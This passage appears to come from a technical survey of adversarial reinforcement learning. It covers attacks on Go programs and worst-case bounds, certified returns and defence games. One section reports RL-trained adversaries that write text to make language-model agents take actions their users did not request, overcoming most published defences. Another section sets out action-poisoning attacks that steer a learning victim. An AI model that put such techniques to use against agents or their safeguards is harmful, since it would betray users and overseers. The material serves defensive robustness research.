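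Exploration was an obstacle here too. An untrained adversary almost never beats full-strength KataGo, so it gets almost no signal about which moves help, like a learner in the combination lock. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary against weaker versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. An attacker without access to those versions would have found training much harder.

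*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One trained KataGo on positions that contain the circular formation, another alternated between training the victim and training new adversaries, and the third replaced the type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries overcame all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the circular formation. Even if a defended program beats every known adversary, its worst-case performance may therefore be much lower.

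### Language-model agents

More recent adversaries attack agents built on large language models, which read text and can use tools such as a web browser or an email account. The adversary, usually also a language model, writes text that the victim will come across during a task. Reinforcement learning rewards the adversary if the victim then does something its user didn't ask for. With a frozen victim, this is again a single-agent problem, and episodes are often short because the adversary may write just one text before receiving its reward.

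In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained adversaries of this kind that succeeded in most attempts against commercial models, including some with defences designed to stop such attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI described a similar adversary that it trains against its own browser agent to find and repair weaknesses.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against several kinds of attack that adapt to the defence, including adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. The attacks overcame most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. As with the Ant agent whose score fell from 3,765 to 220, the first evaluations had measured only the strength of the attacks that the researchers happened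 to try.

These success rates can't be converted into a distance from V⁻ because they measure how often the victim takes one forbidden action. An agent that reveals a password may still complete its user's task and collect its full reward. Some of the automated adversaries were also weaker than people. In a competition in the same study, human attackers got past defences that had been more effective against automated attacks.

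## How can one tell whether a learned adversary is the worst one?

An adversary's own results can't show whether a stronger attack exists. The worst case is the victim's minimum average return over all permitted attacks, so each attack gives an upper bound on it. If an attack leaves the victim with an average return of 220, the worst case is 220 or lower. A failed attack gives a high upper bound, and another attack may still do much more damage. This is why later attacks were able to beat the "optimal" ones of 2021 by thousands of points. Proving that no attack does more damage requires a lower bound, which takes a different method.

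### An interval for the worst case

In a hypothetical example, an attack leaves the victim with a return of 220, and a certificate (a proof of a lower bound) guarantees at least −500. The true minimum can lie anywhere between −500 and 220, and the midpoint is no more likely than any other value. A second attack that leaves the victim with 400 doesn't change this range. One that leaves 90 lowers the upper end to 90, and a better certificate could raise the lower end.

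If the victim's owner needs a worst-case return of at least 300, the attack shows that the victim falls short. If the owner needs only −600, the certificate shows that the victim meets the requirement. Neither result shows whether the victim would meet a requirement of 0.

The 220 is also an average over only 50 episodes. With a standard deviation of 400, the standard error is about 57, so a 95% upper bound on the expected return is about 313, which is too high to rule out a worst case of 300. Picking the lowest score among many adversaries makes the error worse. If 100 adversaries were equally strong, the lowest of their averages would typically be about 140 points too low. Running the chosen adversary again on fresh episodes removes this bias.

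Both ends of the interval must refer to the same victim, the same permitted disturbances and the same way of adding up rewards. An attack's result is also an upper bound on V⁻, but a certificate for one victim is not a lower bound on V⁻, because another policy may earn less.

Occasionally the rules of a task supply the lower bound, as they did for the attacks on Pong and KataGo.

### Known finite models

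An adversary that knows a finite, discounted MDP can compute lower and upper bounds on V⁻. The operation B from the existence proof, which takes the minimum over actions, leaves V⁻ unchanged, and raising its input never lowers its output. If a list of numbers L is at or below V⁻ in every state, BL is therefore also at or below V⁻. The same holds for lists at or above V⁻.

In the two-state example, all values lie between −10 and 20. Starting from −10 in both states, two applications of B give the exact minimum values, −7 and −10. The upper list, starting from 20, takes 76 applications to come within 0.01 of them. An adversary that has found "go, stay" doesn't need the upper list, because that policy's value of −7 equals the lower bound, which proves that it is a worst-case policy.

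Without discounting, value iteration can stop too early. Suppose that at every step the victim succeeds with probability 0.0001, fails with probability 0.0001 and otherwise stays where it is. Its probability of eventually succeeding is 0.5. Value iteration starting from zero gives 0.0001 after the first sweep, and a program that stops once the values change by less than 0.001 will return 0.0001 instead of 0.5.

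This kind of error matters in probabilistic model checking, which computes the lowest and highest probabilities of events in randomised systems. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that it also affects practical benchmarks. One remedy is interval iteration, which updates a list of lower bounds and a list of upper bounds until they nearly meet. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues produced a version with a machine-checked proof of correctness in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025). Their implementation controls rounding so that arithmetic errors can't invalidate the bounds. They first have to preprocess the MDP because loops can keep the two lists apart forever, as in Ross's waiting example, where the lower list stays at 0 and the upper one at 1.

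*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) avoids this preprocessing. It runs ordinary value iteration from below, uses the result to guess an upper bound, and then proves that the bound holds.

Checking a bound can be much easier than finding it. In the discounted case, a list x is a valid lower bound if x ≤ Bx in every state, as in the earlier linear program. The two-state example has four such inequalities, which anyone can check by hand without trusting the program that produced x. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) extends such checks to undiscounted problems. There the inequalities alone may not be enough, since the false value of 1 in the waiting example satisfies them. A lower bound on the probability of reaching a target therefore needs a second list, which proves that no policy can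 avoid the target forever from the states concerned.

All these methods also work on the attacker's MDP if it is finite and known. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* points out that solving this MDP gives both the best attack and the victim's guaranteed return.

### Bounds from data

An adversary that learns a small environment from experience can replace unknown probabilities with confidence intervals. It gets a lower bound on V⁻ by assuming the most harmful model within the intervals and taking the most harmful actions. It gets an upper bound by evaluating a policy under the model within the intervals that is best for the victim. If there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true values, both bounds hold with at least that probability.

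Suppose the adversary knows everything about the two-state example except how often "stay" returns the victim to s0. It has tried "stay" 100 times, and the victim has never returned. With 95% confidence, the chance of a return is below 3%, so V⁻ from s0 lies between −7 and about −6.30. After 1,000 trials without a return, the upper bound falls to about −6.93.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) carries out a related calculation that selects the least favourable probabilities within each interval at every sweep. Both of its bounds describe the value under that least favourable model. To get an upper bound on V⁻ in the true environment, an adversary has to use the probabilities most favourable to the victim instead.

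Confidence bounds also show when the adversary has explored too little. In the lock with 20 presses, an adversary that has only seen failed episodes has a policy with value 0. If the victim is known to lose at most 1 per episode, the lower bound is still −1. The interval is as wide as it was before the first episode, whereas the attack's score alone would make the environment look harmless.

### Certified returns for neural policies

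Tables of states are no use when the victim observes images, so several methods instead add Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy acts on it. This makes the victim's behaviour less sensitive to small changes in what it observes. If the adversary alters an observation slightly, the distribution of noisy observations also shifts only slightly, so an outcome that was likely before can't become rare.

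Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a guarantee on the total reward. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and B the adversary's budget for the whole episode, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared changes. If the noisy victim reaches some total reward with probability p when nobody interferes, it still does so under attack with probability at least

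Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The difficult part of the proof is that an adversary can react to the noise it has already seen. Kumar and colleagues show that, for this bound, it is enough to consider an adversary that spends its whole budget on one number in the first observation.

The guarantee requires the victim to keep adding noise after training and the episode to have a limited number of steps. It holds for any network and any environment, including one that isn't Markov. For the expected return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to every possible threshold. They estimate the distribution of returns from 10,000 episodes, so the estimated probabilities are within about 1.4 percentage points of the true ones, with 95% confidence.

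Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the change at each step instead. A limit of κ per step over H steps fits within a total budget of B = κ√H. Their simplest bound on the expected return subtracts

(J_max − J_min) × √(2/π) × κ√H/σ

from the noisy victim's average return without an attack, where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. For a game with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a victim that wins 95% of the time without interference, and κ = σ/10, the two formulas give these guarantees, before any allowance for sampling error:

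| Steps | Policy smoothing | CROP's bound on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 87% | 55% |
| 100 | 74% | 15% |
| 400 | 36% | none |

Both guarantees weaken as episodes get longer. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, but found that they don't scale to a full game. Image size also matters. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by one grey level out of 255 takes a budget of about 0.33 for one frame and 3.3 for 100 frames.

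CROP also bounds percentiles of the return. At 100 steps in the example, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. This bound doesn't depend on J_max or J_min, and Wu and colleagues found it much tighter than the bound on the mean.

To compute their third bound, Wu and colleagues average the victim's Q-values over the noise at each step and work out which actions a permitted disturbance could trigger. They then search every possible sequence of such actions and record the lowest return. This requires a deterministic environment, and the search tree can grow very quickly. The calculation also needs a range for the Q-values. They estimate this range from sampled states and clip the network's outputs to it. In the game Freeway, the bound equalled the victim's return under an actual attack over a wide range of disturbance sizes, so the worst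 case for those victims is known, up to sampling error. In Pong, the method gave non-zero guarantees only for small disturbances.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, criticise CROP for assuming an adversary that doesn't adapt. Their method considers every distribution over episodes within a set statistical distance of the undisturbed one. These include every distribution the adversary can cause, and usually many more, so the lowest expected return among them is a valid lower bound on the expected return under attack. They compute this bound by convex optimisation and report higher certified returns than earlier methods.

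*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) adapts this approach to a measure that penalises variable returns. For a risk-averse evaluator, this measure never exceeds the expected return, so the certificate is also a lower bound on the expected return, though a looser one. Training victims to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds at first, but too much risk avoidance lowered them again.

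A certificate of this kind applies only to the victim with noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) found that adding the noise at run time lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65%, so the researchers deployed the policies without it. An attack on the deployed policy and a certificate for its noisy version concern different victims, so the two results don't give an interval for the worst case of either one.

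Even for a single victim, the gap between what a certificate guarantees and what an attack achieves can be hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues attacked their noisy agents and found them far more robust than the certificate guaranteed, but couldn't tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

### Estimating the worst case without training an adversary

Another approach estimates the victim's worst-case value from records of its ordinary behaviour. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced it under the name WocaR-RL, for victims that don't randomise when deployed. Let A(s) be the set of actions that permitted false observations can trigger in state s. Their worst-attack Bellman operator W turns a list of Q-values into a new one:

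(WQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

The operator is a contraction for γ below 1, for the same reason as B, so applying it repeatedly converges to a unique fixed point. This fixed point is exact if the transitions, the rewards and the sets A(s) are correct and each minimum is computed exactly. The lowest value the adversary can force in s is then the smallest Q(s, a) over the actions in A(s).

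A(s) is difficult to find exactly for a neural network. Liang and colleagues compute limits on the network's outputs over all permitted observations, which gives a larger set certain to contain A(s). Extra actions can only lower the minimum, so the fixed point becomes a lower bound.

That bound may be far too low. In the earlier chain with the crash, the adversary can make the victim stop, which gives a reward of −1, but can't make it crash, which would give −10. If the limits on the network's outputs are too loose to rule out the crash, the computed worst case is −10 when the true one is −1. If the larger set contains every action in every state, the result is V⁻.

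In practice, Liang and colleagues approximate the fixed point with a second network, a critic, trained to reduce the average squared difference between the two sides of the equation on recorded steps. The critic's estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate, because a small average error allows large errors in rare states, and the records may contain few of the states that an attack would lead to. In the lock, for instance, predicting 0 everywhere fits the failed episodes perfectly. For continuous actions, the gradient descent used to find the minimum may miss it, which makes the estimate too high.

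Turning the critic's estimate Q̂ into a proof would require showing that Q̂ ≤ WQ̂ for every state and action, using sets guaranteed to contain A(s). A computer can check this in a finite model. With continuous states there are infinitely many inequalities, and each involves transition probabilities that the learner has only sampled.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar operator for an adversary that adds a small disturbance δ to the victim's action. The operator averages over the victim's random choices and then takes the minimum over δ, so its fixed point gives the exact worst case for an adversary that picks δ before seeing the action. Suppose the victim chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, its reward is the absolute value of the resulting action, and δ can be at most 0.5 in either direction.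 An adversary that picks δ first cannot lower the average reward below 1, but one that sees the action can lower it to 0.5. The practical version again relies on a learned critic and gradient descent.

In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) use the fact that the adversary's best value is the victim's worst value with the sign reversed, so one value function can serve both. They also replace the strict minimum with a softer one by penalising the adversary for departing from a fixed probability distribution over the permitted observations. If one observation gives the victim a value of 0 and the other gives it 10, the true minimum is 0. With a KL penalty relative to an even choice between them, and without the method's extra reward for randomness, the soft minimum is about 0.69 at weight 1 and about 3.8 at weight 10. The fixed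 point solves this modified problem, so even an exact solution overstates the victim's value under the most harmful attack.

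## What changes when the victim learns or adapts?

The attacker's MDP is valid only if the victim is fixed, because the response probabilities the adversary measured go out of date if the victim learns. An adversary that knows exactly how the victim learns could get an MDP again by adding the victim's whole memory to the attack state, but this MDP may be far too large to solve. If the victim also anticipates attacks when choosing its policy, the two sides are playing a game in which each side's best policy depends on the other's.

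### Two rooms

A small example shows the circularity. A victim starts in the left or the right room with equal probability and can't leave. At each step it presses button A, which earns 1 in the left room, or button B, which earns 1 in the right room. The wrong button earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary may show the victim either room at any step.

A victim that believes what it sees earns 10 without interference, and 0 if the adversary always shows it the wrong room. If the victim expects this lie and presses the opposite button, it earns 10 again. But then the adversary should show it the right room, which brings the victim's earnings back to 0.

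*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trains victim and adversary in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. Each turn is a problem for a single learner, but alternating does not guarantee a stable pair of policies. In the two rooms, a victim that neither randomises nor remembers anything could switch forever between believing and disbelieving.

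The victim can escape the cycle by ignoring what it sees. If it always presses A, it earns 5 on average, whatever the adversary does. No policy without memory guarantees more, because in each room the adversary can show whichever picture makes the right button less likely. A victim that remembers its rewards can guarantee an average of 9.5 by pressing A once and switching to B for good if it earns nothing.

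### A victim that commits first

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* asks which policy the victim should choose if the adversary will learn that policy and respond with its best attack. Preparing for one known attack isn't enough, because an adversary could even announce a false plan to lure the victim into a weak policy. The paper therefore treats defence as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds:

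π* ∈ argmax over π of ( min over ν in BR(π) of V^{π,ν} )

V^{π,ν} is the victim's value when it follows π under attack ν, and BR(π) is the set of the adversary's best attacks against π. The inner minimum matters when the adversary has a goal of its own and several attacks serve that goal equally well, because the victim then assumes the one that hurts it most. If the adversary only wants to lower the victim's reward, the inner minimum is the victim's value under an optimal attack.

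When the adversary can falsify the victim's observations, computing even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard, and it stays NP-hard if both sides must use policies without memory. This is because a victim facing a single, fixed attack already has to plan with unreliable observations, so its problem is a partially observed MDP.

The victim's problem becomes tractable if it sees the true state and the adversary can't falsify it. For an adversary that overrides actions and only wants to do damage, the victim can work backwards from the last step:

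U_h(s) = max over a of ( min over a′ of [ r_h(s, a′) + Σₛ′ T_h(s′ | s, a′) U_{h+1}(s′) ] )

Here a is the action the victim chooses and a′ is any action the adversary may substitute for it. The adversary sees a before it picks a′, so the victim gains nothing by randomising.

In the two-state example from the earlier sections, suppose that the adversary can override actions in s1 but not in s0. The best policy without an adversary, "go, back", then leads into the trap, and its value falls from about 10.53 to −7. A victim that plans for the adversary plays safe in s0 and keeps a value of 10. The right defence depends on what the adversary can tamper with, since "go, back" was immune to false observations.

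The paper proves that finding an optimal defence is tractable in two cases, both for fully observed environments without false observations. Against an adversary that only wants to do damage, the victim can compute an optimal stationary defence in polynomial time, or learn one from polynomially many samples. Against an adversary with other goals, the victim can compute an optimal defence in polynomial time if it knows the environment and episodes have a fixed length. If the adversary can tamper with rewards, both results also require that rewards take only finitely many possible values.

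On the lava grid, the optimal attacks reduced an undefended victim's value to −100, 0 and −160. The defence algorithm finds the path between the two regions where the adversary can interfere. This path is as short as the exposed one, so the victim keeps its full value of 3 under the strongest possible attack. If the safe path were two moves longer, the value would fall to 1, since the victim would enter the goal only on its last step. The victim also has to know which regions are unsafe.

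### No single defence may be best from every state

The Stackelberg problem fixes how runs start. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that without a fixed start, an optimal stationary defence against false observations may not exist. They counted a policy as optimal only if no other policy guarantees more from any state.

The two rooms show how this can happen. Always pressing A guarantees 10 from the left room and 0 from the right, while always pressing B does the reverse. No memoryless policy guarantees 10 from both. Memory reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. A victim that tries A first is guaranteed 10 from the left room and 9 from the right, while one that tries B first is guaranteed 9 from the left and 10 from the right.

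The conflict disappears if the victim only needs to maximize its average value over a known distribution of starting states. In a finite discounted MDP, the value that a memoryless policy guarantees is then the smallest of finitely many values, one for each deterministic attack. Each of these values changes continuously with the policy, so some memoryless policy achieves the highest guaranteed value. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the usual definition of optimality doesn't suit this problem and suggested studying other definitions or policies with memory.

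*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) follows the second suggestion. SA-MDP, short for "state-adversarial MDP", is Zhang and colleagues' name for an MDP with false observations. The paper gives an algorithm for computing near-equilibria between a victim and an adversary that both use the past. In its numerical examples, memory changes both the victim's best policy and how much damage the adversary can do.

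### A victim that adapts between episodes

A victim that has prepared for the worst attack may be needlessly cautious when the actual attacks are weak. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu and colleagues therefore let the victim choose a new policy πₜ before each episode, based on the rewards it has earned so far. Let J(π, ν) be its expected reward with policy π under attack ν. Its regret after T episodes is

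Regret(T) = max over π of Σₜ [ J(π, νₜ) − J(πₜ, νₜ) ]

A victim with low regret does almost as well as the best single policy for the attacks that it actually faced.

Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always keep this regret below a polynomial in the size of the problem times T^α, for any α below 1. In their example, the victim starts in a good state. At each step, one of two actions keeps it there and the other moves it permanently to a bad state. It receives a reward of 1 if it is still in the good state at the last step. The adversary always shows it the same dummy state, so the victim faces the earlier lock without visible states, which is like testing 2^H slot machines of which only one pays out.

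The argument works only if the victim doesn't know which actions are right. In the proof as written, the same action is right at every step, so a victim that knew the environment from training could repeat it. A modified example avoids this problem by having the environment draw a random bit at each step, which the victim has to match. One mistake loses the reward of 1 at the end. The adversary flips the bit it shows the victim at some steps, following a secret pattern, and hides any mistake. Even a victim that knows the environment perfectly has to guess which of 2^H patterns the adversary is using, and it learns only from the final reward whether the whole guess was right.

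In both examples the adversary makes very different states look alike. Liu and colleagues note that their result may not apply if the adversary can only make small changes and similar states have similar rewards and transitions, as in many simulated robot tasks.

They then set the victim a more modest goal, which is to compete with the best policy in a finite set that it has prepared during training. The victim treats each policy in the set as a slot machine and runs EXP3, an algorithm that shifts probability towards the machines that have paid well while still trying the others. With n policies, its average regret per episode is at most

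2H √(n ln n / T)

For n = 5, about 3,200 episodes reduce this to 10% of the largest possible reward, and about 320,000 reduce it to 1%.

This guarantee depends on which policies are in the set. If a policy outside the set would earn up to g more than the best one in it against some attack, the victim's regret against all policies can be larger by g per episode. The set of all deterministic policies is finite and always has g = 0, but it is usually enormous. Liu and colleagues also construct environments in which any set with fewer than 2^H policies has a g of at least 1/4. Their training method builds the set by repeatedly looking for the policy that most improves on the existing ones under some attack.

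### A victim that is still in training

An adversary may do more lasting damage if it interferes while the victim is learning, because it can then influence what the victim learns. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies an adversary that can replace the victim's actions before they reach the environment. The victim sees the resulting reward and next state but doesn't know its action was replaced, so it attributes them to the action it chose.

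The adversary wants the victim to learn a target policy π†. Its loss is the number of steps on which the victim chooses some other action, and its cost is the number of steps on which it replaces the victim's action. Swapping the target action with the best one teaches the victim to choose the target action, but the adversary incurs a high cost by replacing that action every time, and the victim still earns the best possible reward.

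Liu and Lai's attack instead leaves the target action alone. When the victim chooses any other action, the adversary replaces it with the action that has the lowest Q-value under π†, with probability α, and with the target action otherwise. Every departure from the target then appears to cost the victim at least αΔ, where Δ is the smallest gap, over all states and steps, between the value of π† and its lowest Q-value. A victim whose total regret is at most R can't afford more than R/(αΔ) departures, so in expectation

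cost ≤ loss ≤ R/(αΔ)

The better the victim's learning algorithm, the fewer actions the adversary has to replace. Suppose α = 1, Δ = 0.1 and the victim's regret grows like the square root of the number of steps, reaching 10,000 after a million steps. The adversary replaces at most 10% of the actions in the first million steps and at most 1% in the first hundred million.

The adversary has to know the environment for this attack, because it needs the Q-values of π†. In Liu and Lai's second attack, LCB-H, the adversary doesn't need to know the environment or the victim's algorithm. It estimates the Q-values as it goes, using only the states, actions and rewards it observes. When it makes a harmful replacement, it picks the action whose Q-value could be lowest given the data, which is the same optimism that helps an adversary explore. It makes such replacements with probability 1/H, so that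 it still sees enough episodes that follow π† to estimate the Q-values reliably.

The guarantee for LCB-H makes a stronger assumption about the victim. The adversary's replacements change as it learns, so the victim has to have low regret even in a changing environment. The bound on the cost is also about H times larger, and it has an extra term for the adversary's own exploration,

307 × SAH⁴ ln(2SAT/p)/Δ²

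where T is the number of steps and the whole bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4p. Liu and Lai tested the attack with ten states, five actions, ten steps per episode and a billion episodes. The mean rewards there lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so Δ can't exceed 0.6, and with p = 0.05 this term alone comes to more than 13 billion steps. The whole experiment had ten billion. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at this size, although the measured cost grew only logarithmically with time, as the theory predicts for long runs.

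Teaching a target policy with little interference is a different goal from minimising the victim's reward. Liu and Lai assume that the target policy π† never takes the action with the lowest Q-value in any state, which rules out the worst-case policy π⁻ as a target. If the target action is the most harmful one in a state, replacing the victim's other actions cannot make them look worse than it. For example, if three actions have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the adversary can teach the victim to prefer the action with reward 0.5 but not the one with reward 0. With only two actions per state, the assumption requires the target action to be strictly better than the alternative in every state, so the adversary can teach only the best policy this way.

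An adversary that wants the lowest reward and doesn't mind how much it has to intervene can override every action and carry out π⁻ itself, so the victim's learning makes no difference to the damage.

### An adversary that learns against an adapting victim

The victim was learning in the last two settings, but an adversary that doesn't know how the victim will react has to learn too, and ordinary regret is a poor measure of its success. Suppose a victim falls for a crude attack once and then installs a filter that blocks all attacks. No attack works after that, so the adversary's ordinary regret is almost zero, even though the victim might never have installed the filter if the first attack had been subtler.

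Policy regret accounts for the victim's adaptation. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* studies a learner whose opponent may respond to all the learner's policies so far. The learner's policy regret is the gap between the reward it received and the reward it would have received by using the best single policy from the first episode on, with the opponent responding to that policy. Here, the learner is the adversary, the opponent is the victim, and the reward has the opposite sign.

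They first prove that, for any learner, some opponent with unlimited memory makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes. The opponent remembers the first episode. If the learner used its most likely opening policy, the opponent keeps the learner's reward low from then on. Like the victim with the filter, this opponent gives the learner no second chance, so no algorithm can learn efficiently against every opponent of this kind.

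Even if the victim forgets earlier policies and responds only to the adversary's current one, by a rule that never changes, the adversary may still have to try every policy it has. The proof uses a victim that becomes vulnerable only when the adversary plays one secret policy. The victim's response to one policy doesn't help the adversary predict its response to another, so the regret can be proportional to the number of policies. On the 10 by 10 grid with five actions and 20 steps, the adversary has 5²⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

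Nguyen-Tang and Arora restore efficient learning by assuming that the opponent also responds consistently. If two of the learner's policies agree in some state at some step, the opponent's responses to them must agree there too. The learner can then study the responses one state at a time, and its policy regret grows only like √T. The result extends to opponents that remember the last m policies, if the learner knows an upper limit on m. The learner should then rarely change its policy, because after each change it must wait for the opponent to forget the old one. The learning is efficient only in the number of episodes, since the algorithms need an exponential amount of computation.

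Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent would naturally respond consistently, but an opponent that plans ahead often would not. Suppose the victim chooses between two corridors, and the adversary starts to attack in the left one. A sensible victim changes its choice at the entrance, even though the adversary's behaviour there is the same as before. A consistent victim would react only to the adversary's behaviour at the entrance itself. When the victim always plays its best response to the current attack and the two sides' rewards are directly opposed, they cite a different algorithm that also achieves regret of order √T.

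Their model has both sides act on the true state, so it is a better fit for an adversary that plays against the victim than for one that falsifies the victim's observations. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies games in which the players don't see the full state. It also replaces the sharp memory limit with memory that fades. The learner repeats one policy until earlier ones have almost no influence, and only then starts to collect data. If that influence shrinks by a tenth with every episode, it falls to less than a millionth of its original size after 132 episodes.

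### A victim that changes without a pattern

A victim may also change its policy between episodes for reasons unrelated to the adversary, which changes the transition probabilities of the attacker's MDP, perhaps arbitrarily. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner in such an environment can achieve regret of the order of √((SA)^H T) after T episodes, and that no algorithm can do better in the hardest cases. The average regret per episode goes to zero as T grows, but with 100 states (S), five actions (A) and 20 steps per episode (H), the formula gives about 10⁵⁴ episodes before it falls to 1.

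They also show that the adversary's best policy may have to use the history of the episode. For example, if a victim switches between two versions of itself, the adversary can use the first few responses to work out which version it is facing in that episode.

The exponent shrinks if the victim is unpredictable at only a few steps. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, let the transitions change arbitrarily at Λ fixed steps per episode and keep them stable at all others. Their method separates the probability of reaching a state into a stable part, which the learner can optimise, and a part that depends on what happened at the unstable steps. When those steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, its regret after K episodes is of the order of

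H √(K (SA)^{Λ+1})

up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states and five actions, each additional unstable step multiplies the number of episodes needed by 500. If the learner only has to compete with policies that ignore the history of the episode, a second algorithm reduces this factor to 5, but the number of episodes it needs starts from a larger base, proportional to S³ instead of S.
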